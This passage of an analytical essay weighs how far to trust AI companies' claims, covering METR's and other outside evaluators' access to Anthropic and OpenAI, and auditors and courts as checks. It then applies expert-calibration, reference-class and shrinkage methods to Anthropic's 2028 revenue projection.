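Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR's incentives are better. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised redactions.

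Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and too many personal ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks that many METR employees would have to withdraw under the independence rules that bind accountants. The objection has force, but METR published several conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike. A captured evaluator would have been less likely to write "plausible that they had crossed". The evidence on selective access from company meetings suggests a subtler danger, that an evaluator who wants to be invited back will soften findings slightly, in ways no reader could notice.

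### Who may see, redact and publish

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced broader terms for future work. Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

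Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee level" access. On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. The table compares the published terms for two of these assessors with METR's terms at Anthropic.

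| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
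| What evaluators may say about the gaps | Whether they think each redaction was justified | How redactions limited their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected their conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish results about such models. If Transluce had been inside OpenAI in September, it could have learned how strong the unreleased model behind the Millennium Prize proof was, but readers would still have had to wait for OpenAI to tell them. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the complete findings.

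Apollo Research may not publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers can see that the company had an answer and withheld it. This restores some of the pressure to disclose in Grossman's apple example.

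Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work, and welcomes the programme as a whole but concludes it falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the access as much more restrictive than Altman had pledged. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

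### Four inspectors and the claims they miss

Financial auditors have the strongest legal position of any of these inspectors, because listed companies must hire them and give them the records they need. They check whether past transactions happened and whether the accounts treat them properly, but not whether customers will come back. In SiliconANGLE's *The AI boom's missing balance-sheet question* (2026), Neil Osnato, who spent 13 years on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, distinguishes between the capacity a data-centre customer requests, the capacity it uses, and the demand that lasts. An auditor can confirm a signed contract to buy computing power, which is evidence of requested capacity, but the contract doesn't show that the customer will use the computing power profitably or renew on similar terms.

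Courts can compel evidence that companies would not volunteer, but they act after investors have lost money, and only on claims specific enough to be false. Many cases settle without a ruling on whether the claim was true. Outside evaluators can examine a claim earlier, but only on terms the company accepts.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York and California rely on developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A compulsory audit would fix one weakness that Gyges identifies, because a developer couldn't end it after an unwelcome finding. The value of the Illinois audits will depend on how independent the auditors are and how much of their work the public can read. The audits are also about safety,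 so an auditor would have no reason to check whether the developer's customers make money.

None of these inspectors can yet confirm that businesses as a whole earn more from AI than they spend on it, because only those businesses could supply the evidence. An auditor could check the order book behind an executive's remark that demand exceeds supply, but nobody outside the company would see the result unless the company published it. Altman's plan to spend $1.4 trillion depended on future revenue, which an auditor could not check.

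Klein's callers face the least outside inspection. They were not selling shares to him, so an investor would struggle to sue them, and most were anonymous. METR's work is relevant to their prediction about AGI because faster progress makes an early date more likely. But METR published no forecast of future models, and what it saw of Anthropic's forecasts is redacted.

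## How to work out the discount for a particular claim

When no inspector can verify a claim, listeners have to decide how much to discount it. Researchers have developed more careful methods than intuition, including scoring speakers on questions with known answers, comparing the claim with the outcomes of similar cases, and adjusting a speaker's short track record towards the average for similar speakers.

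### Experts who take a test first

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed his classical model for questions that data cannot answer, such as how a radioactive cloud would spread. Besides those questions, experts answer calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the researchers do or soon will. For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high estimates, usually choosing the low and high ones to leave a 5% chance that the truth is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

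The researchers score each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly. If an expert gives ten ranges with 90% confidence and three of the true answers fall outside them, her accuracy score is about 7%. If seven do, it is about nine in a million. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Accuracy scores typically differ by a factor of about 10,000 within a panel of five, while informativeness differs far less, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

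Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. The weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts in all but one study, but the weights were scored on the same questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke then set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored them on the rest, for every possible split. The weighted combination still beat the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times.

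The weighted ranges were about twice as informative as those from the simple average, but only about three-quarters as statistically accurate. Someone who cares more about avoiding surprises than about precision could reasonably prefer the simple average. Cooke invented both the weighting method and the score on which it came out ahead.

Earlier tests gave weaker results. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, and luck alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but not across an expanded set of 40. Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to weighting. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and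 five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails 50%. With one tail removed, the remaining tosses favour the expert who expected heads by four to one. The combined forecast then gives tails only 32%, and it is tested on the missing tail.

An investor can't make a chief executive take such a test, but can use past forecasts as calibration questions if they came with ranges and resemble the new claim. A good record of forecasting next quarter's sales is weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2030. The investor also needs many forecasts, and four from Anthropic are far too few. Colson and Cooke found that dropping a single question could change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more, and that the weights stabilized only when they used about 70% of the questions.

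### Starting from similar cases

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster looks at how similar cases turned out before considering the speaker. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in the 1970s. Kahneman liked to illustrate it with a textbook that he and some colleagues expected to finish writing in 18 to 30 months. When he asked a colleague how similar teams had fared, the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

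Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, turned the idea into a planning tool and collected data on 16,000 large projects. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) reports that 47.9% of them came in on budget, 8.5% on budget and on time, and 0.5% on budget and on time with the promised benefits. These figures show that planners' forecasts need correcting, but they don't show that Flyvbjerg's method corrects them well. In 2004 consultants reviewed a tram line in Edinburgh that planners expected to cost £320 million. Using the costs of past rail projects, they calculated that the city would need £400 million to be 80% sure of staying within budget. The trams opened three years late and cost about £628 million in 2004 prices, so the method closed only about a quarter of the gap between the planners' estimate and the final cost.

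Mauboussin and Callahan of Morgan Stanley applied the method to OpenAI's forecast that revenue would grow from about $13 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, or 72.7% a year. They looked at almost 3,700 five-year periods in which an American company started with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion, and no company grew that fast. One conventional rule puts the chance of something that has never happened in 3,700 trials at 1 in 3,702.

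That overstates the amount of history, because the periods overlap. In another of their samples, 18,897 periods came from only 2,229 companies. If the ratio is similar here, the 3,700 periods come from about 440 companies. The same rule then gives roughly 1 in 440, which is still small but about eight times the earlier answer.

Choosing the reference class is the hardest part. Some readers asked whether software companies would be a fairer comparison. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*, answered that no subset of the sample can contain a faster-growing company than the whole. That is correct, but fast growers can be more common in a subset. The best comparison would be companies of this size that had just tripled their sales, and hardly any exist. Mauboussin and Callahan also note that most of the fastest growers got there by buying other companies, as AOL did with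 Time Warner. However, their American sample leaves out ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, ByteDance's revenue grew from $1 billion to $100 billion in six years, while Microsoft's took 28.

### Pulling a short record towards the average

Shrinkage is a correction for short track records. A speaker who has done unusually well on a few forecasts has probably been both good and lucky, so the best guess about the accuracy of her next forecast lies between her own record and the average for similar speakers. The more forecasts she has made, the closer the guess should be to her own record.

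The statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris tested this in the 1970s on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average after his first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict his average for the rest of the season. Pulling each figure towards the average of all 18 players reduced the total squared error by about 70%. It didn't help with the best player, Roberto Clemente, who started at .400 and went on to hit .346, while shrinkage predicted about .29. Shrinkage improves predictions overall but can underrate someone exceptional, and Anthropic may be such a case.

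### Anthropic's $190 billion to $200 billion

Two people familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Reuters the company's 2028 revenue projection in August 2026, according to Wang's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. Bankers and investors were valuing the company on revenue forecasts for two years ahead, which is further than they usually look.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. A growing company's revenue for a year is close to its mid-year run rate, so the projection requires a run rate of about $195 billion by the end of June 2028, 20 months later. That means growing about 69% a year, or 14% a quarter. Anthropic grew 14% in October alone. (The 18% or 19% a quarter calculated earlier assumed that fourth-quarter revenue would only match the third quarter's.)

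One check on a claim is how fast similar companies have grown. The research group Epoch AI found only seven American companies in the past fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within ten years, according to The Decoder. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, taking seven years, which is growth of 39% a year. But a forecaster who relied only on these precedents would have given almost no chance to Anthropic's growth in 2026, when its revenue is on course to be more than eleven times the previous year's.

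Recent growth suggests a faster pace. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) compare this year's surge, which they think coding agents may have driven, with the one that followed ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. A similar slowdown would still leave Anthropic's growth well above the 69% it needs. But they also cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August, so Anthropic alone would have to earn about as much in 2028 as the whole market was earning then.

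If Anthropic grows at 39% a year, matching the fastest of the seven companies, its revenue in 2028 would be about $140 billion. If such an estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, about two-thirds of outcomes would fall between $93 billion and $210 billion, and the chance of reaching $190 billion would be about 23%.

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was 2.1 times its forecast from early that year. Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reported a later projection of up to $18 billion for 2026. If the fourth quarter stays at October's pace, revenue for 2026 will be about $53 billion, or three times that forecast. Results for the two years would then average about 2.5 times the forecasts. Taken literally, multiplying $195 billion by that ratio would give nearly $490 billion.

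Shrinking Anthropic's record toward its peers' average makes the correction much smaller. Both forecasts were too low partly because of the same surge in demand, so they count as little more than one. People also study Anthropic's forecasts because the company succeeded. Among 16 developers with an even chance of beating each forecast, one would on average beat four in a row by luck alone. If a company needs three independent forecasts before its own record deserves as much weight as its peers' average, one forecast earns a weight of a quarter. If similar companies, which are also raising money, end up with 80% of the revenue they project, combining 2.5 and 0.8 with those weights gives 1.06 (2.5 to the power of a quarter times 0.8 to the power of three-quarters, because these are ratios). Anthropic's good record therefore roughly cancels the usual allowance for exaggeration, and the projection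 points to about $207 billion.

**How likely the figure would be if prospects were worse.** The figure would still be quite likely, because a high figure helps to sell shares and nobody can test it until early 2029. Anthropic's managers may not know whether it is right either. In November 2025 TipRanks' *Anthropic eyes $70 billion in revenue by 2028 as AI demand soars* gave the company's projection for the same year as $70 billion, so the figure nearly tripled in nine months. However, The Information's *Anthropic's Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* describes a private meeting in October at which the company told potential investors that its growth was slowing. That willingness to share bad news makes a wholly invented projection less plausible, but a sincere projection could still be wrong.

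If the corrected projection is typically wrong by a factor of 2, Anthropic would be about 1.7 times as likely to give this figure with 2028 revenue heading for $195 billion as with revenue heading for $100 billion. That likelihood ratio should shift a listener's estimate slightly toward $195 billion.

The investor has an outside estimate of $140 billion and a less reliable insider's estimate of $207 billion. The standard rule weights each estimate by its reliability, which here moves her about a quarter of the way toward the insider's, to $155 billion. This gives an 80% chance that revenue will be between about $100 billion and $240 billion, and a 28% chance that it will reach $190 billion. Taking the projection at face value would have raised her estimate by $55 billion instead of $15 billion, so her discount is about 73%. Almost all of that discount reflects how little anyone, including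 Anthropic's managers, can know about 2028, rather than dishonesty.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate on 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Anthropic's figure, not independently verified |
| Growth at similar companies | 39% a year | Assumption, based on Tesla and Meta |
| Typical error of the outside estimate | A factor of 1.5 | Assumption |
| Anthropic's results compared with its forecasts | 2.5 times | Average of two forecasts; assumes fourth-quarter revenue at October's pace |
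| Similar companies' results compared with their forecasts | 0.8 times | Assumption |
| Weight on Anthropic's own record | A quarter | Assumption |
| Typical error of the corrected projection | A factor of 2 | Assumption |

The estimate depends more on the assumed growth rate than on the weight given to Anthropic's record. Giving the record no weight lowers the estimate to $144 billion, and giving it a weight of a half raises it to about $166 billion. Assuming growth of 25% a year instead of 39% lowers it to $136 billion, and assuming 60% raises it to about $185 billion. Two investors who disagree about Anthropic's value should therefore spend less time on whether its executives exaggerate and more on how fast demand will grow.

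Banks' forecasts don't settle that. Goldman Sachs analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to be about $685 billion in 2030, according to *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). If revenue grew steadily from October's run rate to that figure, it would be about $214 billion in 2028, so Goldman is slightly more optimistic than Anthropic. But Goldman was helping to sell the shares and had presumably heard what Anthropic told its bankers, so its forecast is hardly independent evidence.

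The value of Anthropic's shares depends heavily on its 2027 revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the yearly return over ten years from buying Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming its revenue after 2027 grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. Revenue of $82 billion in 2027 would give 2.2% to 4.5%, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds, and revenue of $193 billion would give 11.4% to 13.9%. October's run rate was already $81 billion, so revenue of only $82 billion would now require growth almost to stop. Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports a rise that took it to about $1.75 trillion. That is 9 times the revenue Anthropic projects for 2028 and about 11 times the $155 billion estimate.

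An investor can check her assumptions before 2028. At 39% growth, Anthropic would earn about $28 billion in the last quarter of 2027, but it would need about $35 billion that quarter to be on track for its projection.

### A private remark about the next model

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab tells a forecaster over lunch that "something much stronger is close", and the researcher has no track record that the forecaster can score. The forecaster should first turn the remark into a testable claim, for example that within six months the lab will release a model that improves on its current one by as much as its last two releases did combined.

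Next she needs a reference class. Assume that in two of the lab's last six half-years it released a model that met this test. A common rule for short records adds one success and one failure, which gives 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. She has no score for this researcher, so she has to use the average for similar speakers. Assume that lab staff make such remarks 80% of the time when a strong model is coming and, because they are excited by their work and want to recruit, 50% of the time when one isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which raises her estimate to 49%.

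She can learn more by asking the researcher a specific question. If he names a test, a score and a month, and lab staff give such details four times as often when the claim is true, her estimate would rise from 37.5% to about 71%. A researcher who won't give details may be protecting a secret, so silence should lower the estimate only slightly. Three colleagues who have seen the same result should count as little more than one witness.

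The ratio of 1.6 applies only to claims about the next few months, where insiders have an advantage. The same researcher's opinion about AGI in 2029 should get a ratio much closer to 1. The forecaster should also write down what the researcher predicts and when, so that after several lunches she can score his record.

### Insiders, superforecasters or one's own model

Most people don't have time for such calculations and would rather adopt the view of someone they trust. Forecasters disagree about who that should be.

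The case for deferring to insiders is persuasive for claims about next quarter's revenue or the next AI model, but much less so for claims about how customers will behave in 2028. Insiders see orders, costs and unreleased models before anyone else, and supporters can argue that an outsider's forecast is mostly a guess about things insiders can look up. An outsider who cut Anthropic's early revenue forecasts would have made them less accurate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, subject specialists also came closer than superforecasters on the mathematics Olympiad question.

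Superforecasters have the best evidence of skill, because they earned the title on questions that other people had set and scored. Mauboussin and Callahan note that only about 2% of participants in the Good Judgment Project, the team that coined the term, were consistently exceptional. They also have no shares to sell. Their usual method is to start from similar past cases and adjust gradually, which helps most when the past is a good guide, as it wasn't for the Olympiad. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* points out that researchers who test scientific experts lack the thousands of forecasters and years of data that forecasting tournaments on current events have. Long-range AI questions lack them too, so superforecasters' skill on those questions is mostly extrapolated from their record on others.

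One reason to build one's own model is that choosing whom to trust already requires judgement about the subject. Someone who adopts another person's number also can't tell which new facts should change it. And if everyone copies everyone else, surveys and prediction markets stop combining independent opinions. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) reports that professional investors build their own cash-flow models, while individual investors are more willing to take the company's figure at face value.

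A homemade model can still be bad. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that extending a revenue chart without a causal reason for the trend to continue is "mysticism", and the same is true of the 39% used above, which isn't based on any reason customers would buy. A better model would estimate how many businesses will use AI, for which tasks, and what the work is worth to them. Few amateurs could do that well, and an amateur who ignores everyone else's forecasts will usually do worse than one who copies a good forecaster.

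Deferring to others is therefore easiest to justify for the numbers that go into a model and hardest to justify for the model's structure. In the Anthropic calculation, the investor took the run rate from insiders and the growth rate from past companies, but she had to decide for herself how much weight to give each. Anyone who defers to a single expert also makes that decision, but without writing it down.
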